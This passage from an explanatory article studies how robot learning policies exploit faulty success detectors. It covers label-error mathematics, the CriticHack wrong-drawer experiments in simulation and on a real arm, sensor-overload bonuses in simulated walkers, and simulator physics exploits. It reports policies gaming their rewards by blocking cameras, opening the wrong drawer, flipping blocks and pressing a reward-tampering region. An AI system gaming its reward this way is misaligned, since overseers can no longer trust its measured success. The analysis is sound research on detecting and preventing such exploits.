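Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Behaviours that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse if they were common, but usually disappeared if they were rare. The same distinction should apply to a robot. If a detector wrongly passes attempts that end with the gripper high above the bin, the policy may learn to lift higher, which it can do while holding an object. If the detector wrongly passes attempts in which the gripper blocks the camera, the policy may stop lifting.

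A detector with fewer errors can be worse for training. Egashira and colleagues trained a model with a checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct one, and the model's accuracy levelled off. When they made the checker accept near misses on only one side, it passed fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse, probably because the reward pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or too low. A camera that wrongly passed objects placed just short of a plate, but not just beyond it, could bias a robot's movements in the same way.

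These experiments used language models and hand-made flaws, so they can't show how often robots find such errors. They do isolate the mechanism, because the researchers knew the correct answer to every sum.

### How a policy learns to avoid thin objects

False negatives that depend on the object teach a policy what to leave alone. Take a robot that chooses what to pick from a bin of thin and thick objects, and a finger-gap check that misses most of the thin ones. Suppose its grasps truly succeed 90% of the time on thin objects and 70% on thick ones. The false positive rate is 1% for both, but the false negative rate is 80% for thin objects and 2% for thick ones. The expected labels are

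$$\begin{aligned} \text{thin:}\quad & 0.01 + (1-0.01-0.80)\times 0.9 = 0.181 \\ \text{thick:}\quad & 0.01 + (1-0.01-0.02)\times 0.7 = 0.689. \end{aligned}$$

The policy learns to reach for thick objects, although it is better at picking up thin ones. It then gets less practice on thin objects, so its real skill with them may decline too. When only thin objects remain, a label of 0.181 still makes trying better than not trying, unless each step carries a penalty. With QT-Opt's penalty of 0.05 per step, five steps subtract 0.25, so the policy would get a higher reward by ending the attempt immediately.

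Meanwhile, the detector appears to improve. If thin objects make up 30% of true successes at the start, the overall false negative rate is about 25%. If avoidance reduces their share to 5%, the rate falls to about 6%, because the robot has largely stopped picking up the objects that the detector misses. Someone who tracked only this rate could wrongly conclude that the labels had become more accurate.

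The closest experimental evidence again comes from language models. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that rejected every answer in English, including the correct ones. At first it rejected almost all correct answers, but one model learned to answer in Chinese, and its accuracy then improved with a delay. That model had another way to give a correct answer. A robot told to pick up a sheet of paper can't pick up a thick object instead. If the detector rejects every successful paper grasp, the labels contain nothing from which to learn that task. (Levine and colleagues' drop test provided a second route to a success label, which should have made this problem much smaller in their project.)

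### Why rare successes produce unreliable labels

The same detector can produce trustworthy success labels for a good policy and mostly false ones for a poor policy. *Precision* is the share of attempts labelled successes that truly are successes. The *base rate* is the share of all attempts that truly succeed. With a base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-b)}{\pi(1-b) + (1-\pi)a}.$$

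The rates that Kalashnikov and colleagues published for MT-Opt's camera-based detector show how much the base rate matters. In the test data, the base rate was 46% for lifting any object and 7% for lifting a bottle. With the detector's error rates on those two tasks, the precisions are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{lift-any:}\quad & \frac{0.46\times 0.99}{0.46\times 0.99 + 0.54\times 0.02} \approx 98\% \\ \text{lift-bottle:}\quad & \frac{0.07\times 0.95}{0.07\times 0.95 + 0.93\times 0.01} \approx 88\%. \end{aligned}$$

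The bottle detector labelled failures as successes only half as often as the detector for lifting any object, yet about one in eight of its success labels was false, compared with one in 43 for the other detector. In 1,000 bottle attempts, there would be 70 successes and 930 failures, and the detector would label about 66 of the successes and about 9 of the failures as successes.

Because the published rates are rounded, the bottle detector's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put its precision between 93% and 83%. Rounding barely affects lift-any's precision, which stays between 97% and 98%.

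Base rates are usually lowest at the start of training. MT-Opt's first scripted picking program succeeded about 10% of the time. At that rate, the lift-any detector's precision would be 85%. At a base rate of 1% it would be 33%, and at 0.1% only 5%, so 19 out of 20 success labels would be false. (This assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they may not, since a poor policy fails in different ways from a good one.)

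Low precision can hide the difference between two behaviours, although it doesn't reverse their order if the errors are uniform. With the lift-any error rates, a behaviour that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has an average label of 0.02097, compared with 0.02 for one that never succeeds. The expected difference would reach twice its statistical uncertainty only after about 170,000 attempts of each behaviour. With perfect labels, the first behaviour would produce an unmistakable success after about 1,000 attempts on average. This is a good reason to start from demonstrations or a scripted program that already succeeds fairly often.

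MT-Opt fixed the proportion of successes in each training batch, which gave false successes extra weight. If half of the bottle examples in a batch were labelled successes, false successes would make up about 6% of those examples, compared with 0.9% of the original attempts. This rebalancing, which also drew equally from each task, still raised the average success rate across the 12 tasks from 46% to 58%, so the benefit of training more often on rare successes evidently outweighed the harm from repeating false ones.

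### Training that stays near its starting point

Many robot policies begin by copying demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then improves them, often with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy, so that they don't lose what they have learned. With this penalty, the policy redistributes its attempts among the outcomes it already produces instead of adopting whichever behaviour scores highest.

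Let $q_i$ be the starting share of outcome $i$, $q_i'$ its share after training and $r_i$ its score from the detector. A common version of the training goal is to maximize

$$\sum_i q_i' r_i - \beta \sum_i q_i' \ln\frac{q_i'}{q_i}.$$

The first sum is the average score. The second, called the *KL divergence*, measures how far the new shares have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance counts. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another gains nothing, so $r_i - \beta\ln(q_i'/q_i)$ must be the same for every outcome. Solving for the new shares gives

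$$q_i' = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Training therefore multiplies each outcome's share by $e^{r_i/\beta}$ and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind HIL-SERL) applies this standard result to robots.

Suppose a robot has to open a particular drawer, and its detector scores opening the wrong drawer nearly as high as opening the right one. The invented numbers below show what happens when $\beta = 0.5$.

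| Outcome | Starting share | Score | Multiplier $e^{r/\beta}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.15 | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.32 |
| Wrong object | 0.10 | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.19 |
| Other failure | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.48 |

Successes more than double, so the training appears to work. But wrong-object failures nearly double too, even though the detector correctly scores them below successes. Both replace other failures, such as missing the handles altogether, which score only 0.20.

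When $\beta$ is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. Here that average is 0.345, far below both 0.80 and 0.75, so both outcomes become more common. The average rises as the policy improves, and with a smaller $\beta$ it eventually passes 0.75, at which point wrong-object failures start to decline.

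That decline depends on the detector scoring successes higher. The table below repeats the calculation with smaller values of $\beta$, and then with the scores for success and wrong object swapped.

| $\beta$ | Success | Wrong object | Success, scores swapped | Wrong object, scores swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
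| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the two cases look similar. With the swapped scores, the success rate is still rising at $\beta = 0.1$, then collapses as optimization for reward gets stronger. A rising success rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector scores success highest. Real scores also vary within each outcome, and under strong optimization the few highest-scoring attempts matter more than the average.

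The calculation assumes that a wrong-object failure can replace any other kind of attempt. That is plausible if the robot often misses the handles, because it can learn to pull a handle more reliably without learning which one to pull. But if two cubes stand side by side and the policy can change only which one it picks up, a wrong-object failure can replace only a success. If successes and wrong-object failures still make up 0.25 of attempts together, then with the same scores and $\beta = 0.5$, wrong-object failures fall slightly, from 0.10 to 0.094, because they score 0.75 and successes score 0.80.

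In general, an outcome becomes more common during training when it scores higher than the attempts it can replace. *CriticHack* tests this rule by training policies in simulation, and also tries some of those policies on a real arm.

The exponential formula also explains why uniform label errors can do lasting harm. They multiply every difference in expected score by $1-a-b$, which is equivalent to dividing $\beta$ by that factor, so the policy stays closer to where it started. Take a policy that succeeds 15% of the time, with a true reward of 1 or 0 and $\beta = 0.5$. Perfect labels would raise its success rate to 57%. With $a = b = 0.2$ it would reach only 37%, and longer training would not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy.

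The formula only changes how often the starting policy's existing outcomes occur, so a behaviour that never occurs stays at zero. If the drawer example also included the useless gripper position that scores 0.70, at a starting frequency of 1 in 10,000 attempts, the formula at $\beta = 0.5$ would raise that frequency only to about 2 in 10,000. But training a neural network can produce outcomes that the starting policy never did, so *CriticHack* treats the formula as an approximation when the whole network is trained. Testing the starting policy can therefore show which existing failures are likely to become more common, but it can miss a trick that first appears during training.

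## Whether policies on real robots exploit their success detectors

Policies in the large grasping projects had many chances to find an exploit. Pinto and Gupta, Levine and colleagues, QT-Opt and MT-Opt together recorded about 2.2 million attempts on physical robots. Their papers describe detector mistakes, such as missing thin objects and confusing kinds of food, but these were not tricks that a policy learned.

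An exploit could still have gone unrecorded. QT-Opt and MT-Opt used the same detector to reward the policy in training and to score it in tests, so a false success would have counted as a success in both. Someone could have found one only by watching attempts that the detector had marked as successes, and QT-Opt's published review covered only recorded failures.

A large exploit would have been hard to miss, for instance in QT-Opt's bin-emptying test. Once ordinary grasps are labeled successes 96% of the time, a policy gains from exploiting the drop test only if the exploit produces a success label even more often.

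That argument is weaker for difficult objects. Suppose a tiny object is stuck in a corner and a real grasp succeeds 20% of the time. The policy would earn more reward from a motion that makes a pile collapse between the two photographs, if that passes the test half the time. So if nobody saw an exploit in these projects, that is good evidence that the policies didn't depend on false successes, but only weak evidence against rare tricks with the hardest objects.

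It is also weak evidence about other detectors. A robot with an empty gripper can pass a drop test only by making the scene change at the right moment. But a model that scores images of a whole attempt may count an ordinary motion performed on the wrong object as a success, and half-trained robots often make that mistake by accident.

### The wrong drawer in simulation

In *CriticHack*, a 2026 preprint, Luo and colleagues measured how training affects mistakes of this kind. They trained policies in simulation and later ran some of them on a real arm. The robot was instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Robometer, a vision-language reward model, received eight images of each attempt and estimated the probability that the robot had succeeded by the last image. That estimate was the reward.

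The simulator separately recorded how far each drawer moved. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 5.4 centimetres open. It was a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer fell short of that and the upper drawer opened more than 2 centimetres further.

The starting policy, trained only on demonstrations, was a *diffusion policy*, which generates each short sequence of movements by refining random noise in several steps. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts. For comparison, the team trained other copies with the same algorithm and number of attempts, but based the reward on how far the middle drawer had actually opened. This control is essential because any training might make a robot better at pulling handles, including the wrong ones.

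Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged over several training runs.

| Reward | Training runs | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's score | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward's score | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

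The 1.6-point change under true completion is well within the measurement uncertainty, while wrong-object failures rose in every run with a learned reward. Three more runs with Robometer and three with true completion gave similar results.

Two common checks would have missed the problem. One is whether success rises during training, and it did. The other is whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A randomly chosen success from the starting policy scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, which looks respectable. Against wrong-object failures, however, the figure was only 53.9%, close to a coin toss. The overall figure hid this because just 72 of the 424 failures were of that kind:

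$$\frac{72}{424}\times 0.539 + \frac{352}{424}\times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

To test what Robometer responded to, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same images again. With "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, and those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. The model evidently detected that a drawer was opening but not whether it was the right one.

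*Robometer* describes training the model to give a score of zero to videos paired with the wrong instruction. But two instructions picked at random usually describe different actions, so the model could learn to reject most mismatches without learning to tell one drawer from another.

Wrong-drawer openings became more common because they scored far above the failures they replaced, as expected from the reweighting rule. In a second study with a different starting policy, the researchers compared attempts from identical starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer openings.

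Luo and colleagues also used the rule to make predictions before training, which is stronger evidence than explaining the results afterwards. A simulated robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, and Robometer's scores also depended partly on that position. The team predicted that training would make wrong-cube stacks more common in one of three arrangements. These stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

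The result can get much worse with a different training method, which leaves the policy unchanged and trains only a small program to choose among 24 fixed patterns of starting noise. In one drawer run with Robometer's reward, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. But across both tasks and two reward models, wrong-object failures clearly increased in only 11 of the 29 settings tested with this method.

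### The same policies on a real arm

For the hardware test, the team built a full-scale copy of the simulated cabinet and positioned a Franka Research 3 arm and the cameras as in the simulation. They ran the starting policy, three policies trained on Robometer's score and three trained on true completion. None of these policies was trained on the physical robot.

Each of the test's 120 rounds included one trial each of the starting policy, a Robometer-trained policy and a completion-trained policy, in random order, so a gradual change in the hardware should have affected all three about equally. Before every trial, the middle drawer was closed and the upper drawer was open to the same mark. Success now meant opening the middle drawer at least 6 centimetres. A trial counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 centimetres past its mark and did not succeed.

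| Policy | Success | Wrong drawer | Wrong-drawer counts in each set of 40 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% | 3, 4, 3 |
| Trained on Robometer's score | 17.5% | 24.2% | 9, 11, 9 |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% | 3, 5, 4 |

The Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than the completion-trained ones, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0 points. Luo and colleagues chose this comparison before the first trial, so they couldn't have picked it for its result. The interval is wide because each reward had only three training runs. Even so, all three Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the others.

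The evidence that success also rose on the real arm is weaker. The increase from 10.8% to 17.5% is 8 more successes in 120 trials, and the interval for the increase includes zero. An earlier test, with 40 trials per policy and one training run per reward, was too small to settle either question. Wrong-drawer openings rose in that test too, from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training.

The policies learned this exploit in simulation and kept using it on hardware, so an exploit can survive the move to a real robot, where a simulator's quirks no longer help it. The arm received no reward during the trials and could not have discovered anything by practising, so the experiment does not show how often robots find exploits while training on hardware.

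Robometer's scores for the real videos suggest that training on hardware would have pushed the policy the same way. In the starting policy's trials, wrong-drawer openings scored 0.59 on average, successes 0.34, and all trials 0.10. With those scores, gentle training would tend to make both outcomes more common, and strong training could favour the wrong drawer over the right one. There were only 10 wrong-drawer openings and 13 successes, so which average is higher could change with more data.

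The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer sometimes, and training made this mistake more frequent rather than producing a new way to get a false reading from the camera. On the same arm, a corrected version of the reward kept wrong-drawer openings at 10.8%, which is further evidence that the original reward caused the increase.

### Training with false successes on hardware

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm to put a lid on a pot, with the learning done on the robot itself. The arm held the lid from the start and had up to 30 steps to move it into place. After each attempt, a general vision-language model received five images and the instruction, and output 1 for success or 0 for failure as the reward.

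The researchers measured true success by the gripper's position, which had to be within 2.5 centimetres of the target horizontally and 3.5 centimetres vertically. The robot was already holding the lid, so the gripper's position reasonably indicated the lid's, unless the lid slipped in the fingers.

The vision-language model often labeled failed attempts as successes, and the policy trained on its labels performed substantially worse than one trained on true success labels. Gumbsch and colleagues then used 10 demonstrations to improve the model's instruction. After about 100 attempts, a policy trained with the improved instruction had a success rate 20% higher than one trained with the original. Over three training runs, it did about as well as the policy trained on true success labels.

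False successes evidently harmed learning on this robot, but it is less clear whether the policy exploited them. The policy could have learned to hold the lid in a position that the model misclassified as a success, or the wrong labels could have made good and bad movements harder to tell apart. Gumbsch and colleagues describe no trick on the real arm. To separate the two explanations, one would have to check whether false successes became more common during training.

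They did see clear exploitation in simulation, where a robot had to place a nut on a peg and the same kind of model judged every step instead of only the end of each attempt. The reward rose during training, but the policy never succeeded at the task. They didn't repeat this version on hardware because calling the model at every step would have taken too much computation.

Wrong-object failures may also have become more common during hardware training. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, *Robometer* found that RoboReward gave high scores to attempts on the wrong object, and that these false successes reinforced the wrong behaviour while a policy was learning. *Robometer* lists this kind of learning among its real-world applications, so the policy probably learned on a physical robot. If so, this is the closest case to a documented exploit learned on hardware. The evidence would be stronger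 if wrong-object attempts increased substantially, and if they increased less with an accurate reward.

### Researchers' warnings

Researchers who use learned classifiers as rewards often treat exploitation as an established problem. Singh and colleagues, for example, base their warning about it on earlier work, including VICE, a method that uses states from the policy's own attempts as examples of failure during training. Their paper applies a version of VICE to real robots, which learned to push mugs onto a coaster, drape cloth and put books on a shelf.

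One of their design decisions offers indirect evidence. Their system could ask a person to label only a few dozen images, so they had to choose which ones. The common strategy of asking about the images on which the classifier is least certain didn't work very well. Asking about the images it rated most likely to be successes worked better. That would make sense if confident false positives caused most of the damage, but the comparison shows only which labels helped, not what any robot did to produce false positives.

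Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of lecture slides, gives the same warning and a similar remedy. The slides mention a robot trained with a learned classifier that succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 26% for direct imitation of demonstrations. This is good evidence that robots can learn from such a classifier, but a comparison with imitation can't show how much exploitation the remedy prevented.

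Ibarz and colleagues report a related problem in robots that plan by predicting camera images. The planner can exploit inaccuracies in the model and the reward function, which makes the robot's performance inconsistent. For example, if 100 plans are equally good but the predictions contain random errors, the robot will tend to choose the plan whose error most inflates its predicted reward.

This remark deserves some weight because it comes from people who worked with these systems on physical robots. However, it concerns the search for a plan before each movement, not a policy that changes under training, and it includes no count of how often the problem occurred.

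### User reports and anecdotes

In *Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, Kim, Saha and colleagues describe in detail how they taught an inexpensive arm to pick up a cube. They had a working policy after about 40 minutes of training on hardware. They report no exploit, but a person pressed a key whenever the robot succeeded, so there was no automatic detector to exploit. Their account therefore can't show whether exploits are common outside large laboratories, as might be expected where people have less time to build careful detectors.

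The arm sometimes seemed to chase shadows, though Kim and colleagues weren't sure whether it was following the shadow or the shadow was just moving with the arm. Either way, the person's verdict didn't depend on the shadow, so chasing it brought no reward. For most of the training, the policy also received no reward unless a person stepped in to guide it, so it had few opportunities to discover a false success on its own.

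More exotic stories are harder to use as evidence. In one often-repeated anecdote, a robot vacuum that was supposed to learn not to bump into things reportedly learned to drive backwards, because its bumpers were all at the front. This is plausible, since a front bumper wouldn't detect a collision at the back, and an onlooker could have seen that the vacuum was still hitting furniture. But the story deserves little weight because it usually comes without any record of the training or a count of collisions.

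A walking robot that estimates its distance traveled from joint angles could have a similar weakness, because feet that slip on the floor can register as steps forward. This follows from how the sensor works and is not a reported exploit.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of anecdotes, includes a better-documented case in which people served as the detector. They judged from a single camera view whether a robot hand was holding an object, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The collection traces the story to experiments by Christiano and colleagues, whose work Singh and colleagues describe as taking place in simulation. A single real camera would have the same blind spot, but this case is not evidence that a physical robot has exploited it.

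*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, calls reward hacking a practical, everyday issue. Its examples include a robot that learns to trigger a sensor without completing the task. This describes the danger fairly, but it is a generic example and can't count as another observed case.

### Whether small errors matter

Kalashnikov and colleagues consider a slightly noisy reward good enough, based on QT-Opt's strong grasping results and the small number of missed successes in its review. The mathematics of uniform errors also supports this view.

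*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats imperfect reward as a lasting hazard. A robot often has to bring about some condition in the outside world, which it can confirm only through imperfect perception. A cleaning robot may see only part of the office it has to clean. The paper also warns that a learned reward function with many inputs can be vulnerable if it gives extremely high scores in even one direction. This argument is about how optimization can exploit a flaw, and it doesn't depend on how many attempts the detector mislabels today.

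The two views are compatible because they concern different errors. The missed grasps in QT-Opt's review gave the policy no false reward to pursue, whereas Robometer's errors affected a whole category of behaviour that the starting policy already produced.

Gumbsch and colleagues compare missed successes with false ones. In their system, one model rewrites the instruction given to another, and the software keeps a new wording if it reduces errors on a few demonstrations. It weights false successes far more heavily than missed ones. The rates below come from clips of three demonstrations for each of two simulated tasks.

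| Task and wording | False negatives | False positives | $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can, original | 0% | 26.1% | 0.74 |
| Can, rewritten | 31.2% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Square nut, original | 66.7% | 1.4% | 0.32 |
| Square nut, rewritten | 93.3% | 0% | 0.07 |

If errors are uniform, the last column measures how much of the true difference between two behaviours remains in the labels. The original instruction was better on both tasks by this measure, but policies trained with the rewritten instruction succeeded more often on both, even though the nut detector now missed 14 out of 15 successes in the demonstrations.

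Part of the reason may be that true successes are rare early in training. If the robot succeeds once in 100 attempts, the original nut detector would label about 1.7 of those attempts as successes, and only 0.33 of them would be real. The rewritten version would label just 0.07 as successes, but all of them would be real. The policy may also have found more ways to trigger false successes than the demonstrations contained, which would make the original wording worse than its 1.4% false-positive rate suggests. These explanations can't be separated using the published rates, which come from clips of successful demonstrations and not from the failures that a learning policy produces.

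## How exploits in simulation differ

Most of the clear exploits described so far, such as the arm that earned reward by obstructing its camera, happened in simulation. Whether an exploit would also work on a physical robot depends on what it takes advantage of. A *physics exploit* uses an error in the simulated world, such as two solid parts passing through each other. A *criterion exploit* uses a fault in the rule or sensor that decides what counts as success, and every movement in it is physically possible. If the simulator's physics were perfect and the detector stayed the same, only the criterion exploit would still earn reward.

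### Errors in simulated physics

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers, describes how Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could swim. His simulator first used Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed and force as constant within each one. This worked well for typical motion, but the creatures evolved to exploit its errors.

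The error is easy to calculate for a part that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. If it oscillates at $\omega$ radians per second and each step lasts $\Delta t$ seconds, Euler's method multiplies its energy at every step by

$$1 + (\omega\,\Delta t)^2.$$

With $\omega\,\Delta t = 0.01$, the energy doubles in about 7,000 steps. If the part swings ten times faster, the energy doubles in about 70. A real spring gains no energy, so a real swimmer could not copy a stroke that depended on this gain. After such exploits were fixed, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

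Robot simulators have a similar problem with contact. *IndustReal* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained a simulated arm to insert pegs into holes only 0.5 to 0.6 millimetres wider than the pegs. Simulated parts inevitably overlap a little when they touch, and the paper warns that a policy can exploit this to earn reward in ways unlikely to work on a real robot. For example, a peg that can sink into the rim of the hole doesn't need to be lined up properly.

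To prevent this, the team measured the deepest overlap $d$ in each attempt by checking 1,000 points on and inside the peg. They ignored the reward from any attempt with an overlap of more than 1 millimetre, and multiplied the reward from the others by

$$1 - \tanh(d/\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ sets how quickly the reward shrinks as the overlap grows. The policy trained this way succeeded in 85–88% of simulated attempts, whether or not the count excluded successes with large overlaps. Without the correction, or with only half of it, success stayed below 40%.

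The experiment shows that the correction helped the arm learn, but it provides weaker evidence that the uncorrected policy relied on overlaps. If it had, its success rate should have been high when all successes were counted and low when only realistic ones were, but it was below 40% either way. The complete system, with the correction, later succeeded in 83–99% of attempts on a real arm, depending on the task. Tang and colleagues compared the corrected and uncorrected versions in simulation, so the prediction that overlap tricks would fail on hardware is based on physics and was not tested.

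A policy that succeeds in simulation by pushing a peg through the rim of a hole can safely be expected to fail on hardware, where the peg stops at the rim and anyone testing the policy will see it. Failure on hardware doesn't prove that a policy was exploiting the simulator, since simulators also contain errors that no policy exploits. Ibarz and colleagues found that most of the error in their simulations of legged robots came from the motors and from unmodelled delays.

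### A walker paid for corrupting its own sensor

Criterion exploits can carry over to hardware, as the wrong-drawer policies did in Luo and colleagues' experiment. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) gives a simpler example. A robot that should stack blocks gets a reward based on the height of a block's bottom face, so it may learn to turn the block upside down instead. A physical arm can do the same, and would earn the same reward if its sensors measured the same height.

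In that example the rule is at fault. To study a faulty sensor, the researchers modified Ant, a standard simulation of a four-legged walker that normally earns reward for moving forward and staying upright. Their modification represents an inertial sensor that overloads when the feet hit the ground too hard, so that the robot appears to be moving faster than it is. Let $F$ be the total contact force and $v$ the forward speed, in the simulator's units. The walker receives

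$$\text{bonus} = \begin{cases} 10F & \text{if } F > 400 \text{ and } v > 3.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus is therefore at least 4,000 in a single step, which is much larger than the ordinary reward for speed. The researchers excluded the bonus when they measured how well the robot walked.

Over ten training runs, TD3, a standard learning algorithm, did worse with the bonus than without it. Opryshko and colleagues suspect that the walker kept pursuing hard impacts that had been rewarded before, and that this didn't produce a stable gait. If so, a faulty sensor can ruin a policy even if it never provides a steady source of reward.

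They made a similar change to HalfCheetah, a simulated runner. The change represents a downward-facing camera that estimates speed from the movement of the ground and reads too high near the surface. The runner got a bonus for keeping its front end low while moving fast. In both tasks, TD3 prioritized the bonus over the intended movement.

A real robot could stamp or crouch. But the researchers chose the malfunction, its thresholds and the size of the bonus. The experiment therefore shows that a learning algorithm will exploit such an error if it exists, not that stamping produces one in real inertial sensors. A real walker might also break a leg or trip a safety cutoff before it learned to exploit the error.

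### What changes on hardware

Moving to hardware removes physics exploits but can add criterion exploits. A simulated touch sensor doesn't wear out unless someone programs it to, while Calandra and colleagues had to replace the gels on their real touch sensors several times. A real camera can also get dirty, or the gripper can block its view of the object. A policy on hardware may therefore encounter sensor errors that it could never have encountered in simulation. An exploit that depends on such an error can also stop working when the error is fixed, for example when someone cleans a smudge off the lens.

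A physical robot also has much less opportunity to find exploits. In simulated tests of QT-Opt, Kalashnikov and colleagues ran up to 1,000 virtual robots at once and could finish a large experiment in a few hours, whereas collecting their real data took four months.

The real arms were also more restricted. According to Ibarz and colleagues, the software for the Google grasping projects rejected any movement that would take the arm outside the space above the bin, and it could also limit the arm's speed. A force sensor at the wrist can stop an arm when it hits something. The limits in QT-Opt were so strict that the robot could not reach some small objects in the corners of the bin.

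Exploration on physical robots often starts from a script. QT-Opt's script chose a random point above the bin, lowered the open gripper, closed it and raised it again. It produced about 200,000 attempts, nearly all variations on an ordinary grasp. When the learned policy took over data collection, it still chose a random action 20% of the time, so it could find new behaviors, but mostly ones close to grasping.

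In many experiments, a person watches the robot and would probably stop it if it began waving at the camera. Such supervision can't explain the results of the largest projects, such as QT-Opt, whose robots ran unattended at night and on weekends.

### The odds of finding a trick by chance

Suppose a behaviour that fools the sensor occurs with probability $p$ in each attempt, independently of the others. In $n$ attempts, the expected number of occurrences is $np$, and the chance of at least one is

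$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table compares a small laboratory experiment, a project the size of QT-Opt and a very large simulation.

| Attempts | Expected occurrences if $p$ is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of at least one | Expected occurrences if $p$ is 1 in 1 million | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 39% | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 580,000 | 580 | over 99.9% | 0.58 | 44% |
| 100 million | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 100 | over 99.9% |

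A laboratory that makes 500 attempts will probably never see an exploit that occurs once in 1,000. But the same exploit would have appeared about 580 times in QT-Opt's roughly 580,000 attempts, and the other large Google projects made even more. Small samples alone therefore can't explain why so few exploits have been reported on hardware.

Physical robots make far fewer attempts than simulated ones, which could explain why rarer tricks don't appear on them. If a trick takes three unusual movements in a row, and each has a 1% chance of occurring, the sequence has a one-in-a-million chance. A simulation with 100 million attempts would produce it about 100 times, while a project the size of QT-Opt would more likely than not miss it.

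An algorithm may not need many false successes to learn a trick, because it can train on the same recorded attempt repeatedly. Ibarz and colleagues report that in the last phase of QT-Opt's training, the algorithm drew up to 480 stored examples for every new step the robots recorded.

The calculation also treats $p$ as fixed, but training can change it. A trick that never appears in an untrained robot's attempts can become likely once the robot is good at its real task. In a third task, Opryshko and colleagues gave a simulated arm a bonus of 50 for keeping its tip inside a small region for 15 consecutive steps, as if it were holding down a button that tampers with its reward. Random movements would almost never do this. The arm's real task was to reach a target that moved to a new place in each attempt, and when the target happened to be inside the region, the arm earned the bonus by doing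 its job. TD3 consistently learned the trick from there. Similarly, Ant had to become a fast walker before it could earn the bonus for overloading its sensor.

Whether a training run finds an exploit also depends heavily on chance. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study in which a language model learned mathematics from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. In five of ten otherwise identical runs, the model found answers, most of them empty, that the judge wrongly accepted, and training collapsed. If robots are similar, a project that does only one long training run might miss an exploit that a second run would find.

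### Why there are few reports from real robots

The best-supported explanation is that the large grasping projects used crude checks tied closely to the physical result, so an empty gripper could rarely pass them. The clearer cases of exploitation involve learned detectors, including those in the simulations by Luo and colleagues and by Gumbsch and colleagues.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, reports a compatible pattern. As verdicts become easier to produce, earlier and more frequent, a high score becomes less informative about the task. But crude and learned checks are hard to compare fairly, because researchers have studied exploitation of learned detectors mostly in simulation, where tricks are easier to find. Simple readings can also be exploited, as the gripper-waving robot in Hertweck and colleagues' study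 shows.

Narrow action spaces probably helped too. Because the drop test kept the arm out of view, QT-Opt's policy couldn't block the camera during the test. It is less certain how much the other limits helped, because nobody seems to have trained the same robot with the same detector and a wider range of movements.

Another possible explanation is that the detectors' errors were random, so a policy could not learn to exploit them. The evidence is mostly against this, since the known errors on thin objects, small objects and similar kinds of food are all repeatable. More plausibly, most repeatable errors were false negatives, which withhold reward instead of giving it. That remains a conjecture, because MT-Opt's detector also produced false positives for lifting milk, and Kalashnikov and colleagues published no review of QT-Opt's recorded successes.

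The missing review explains how a rare exploit could have escaped notice, but it is no evidence that there was one.

Finally, researchers may have seen exploits and not published them. Someone who finds a robot holding its gripper in front of the camera can move the camera, restart training and never mention it in the paper. Simulated exploits are easier to reproduce and make good anecdotes, which may be why people collect them. Ibarz and colleagues warn in their review that a policy can exploit a learned reward even when the reward model keeps learning alongside it, which may reflect experience they didn't report. They don't describe a case, so there is no way to estimate how many exploits have gone unpublished.

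## Checks that catch false successes

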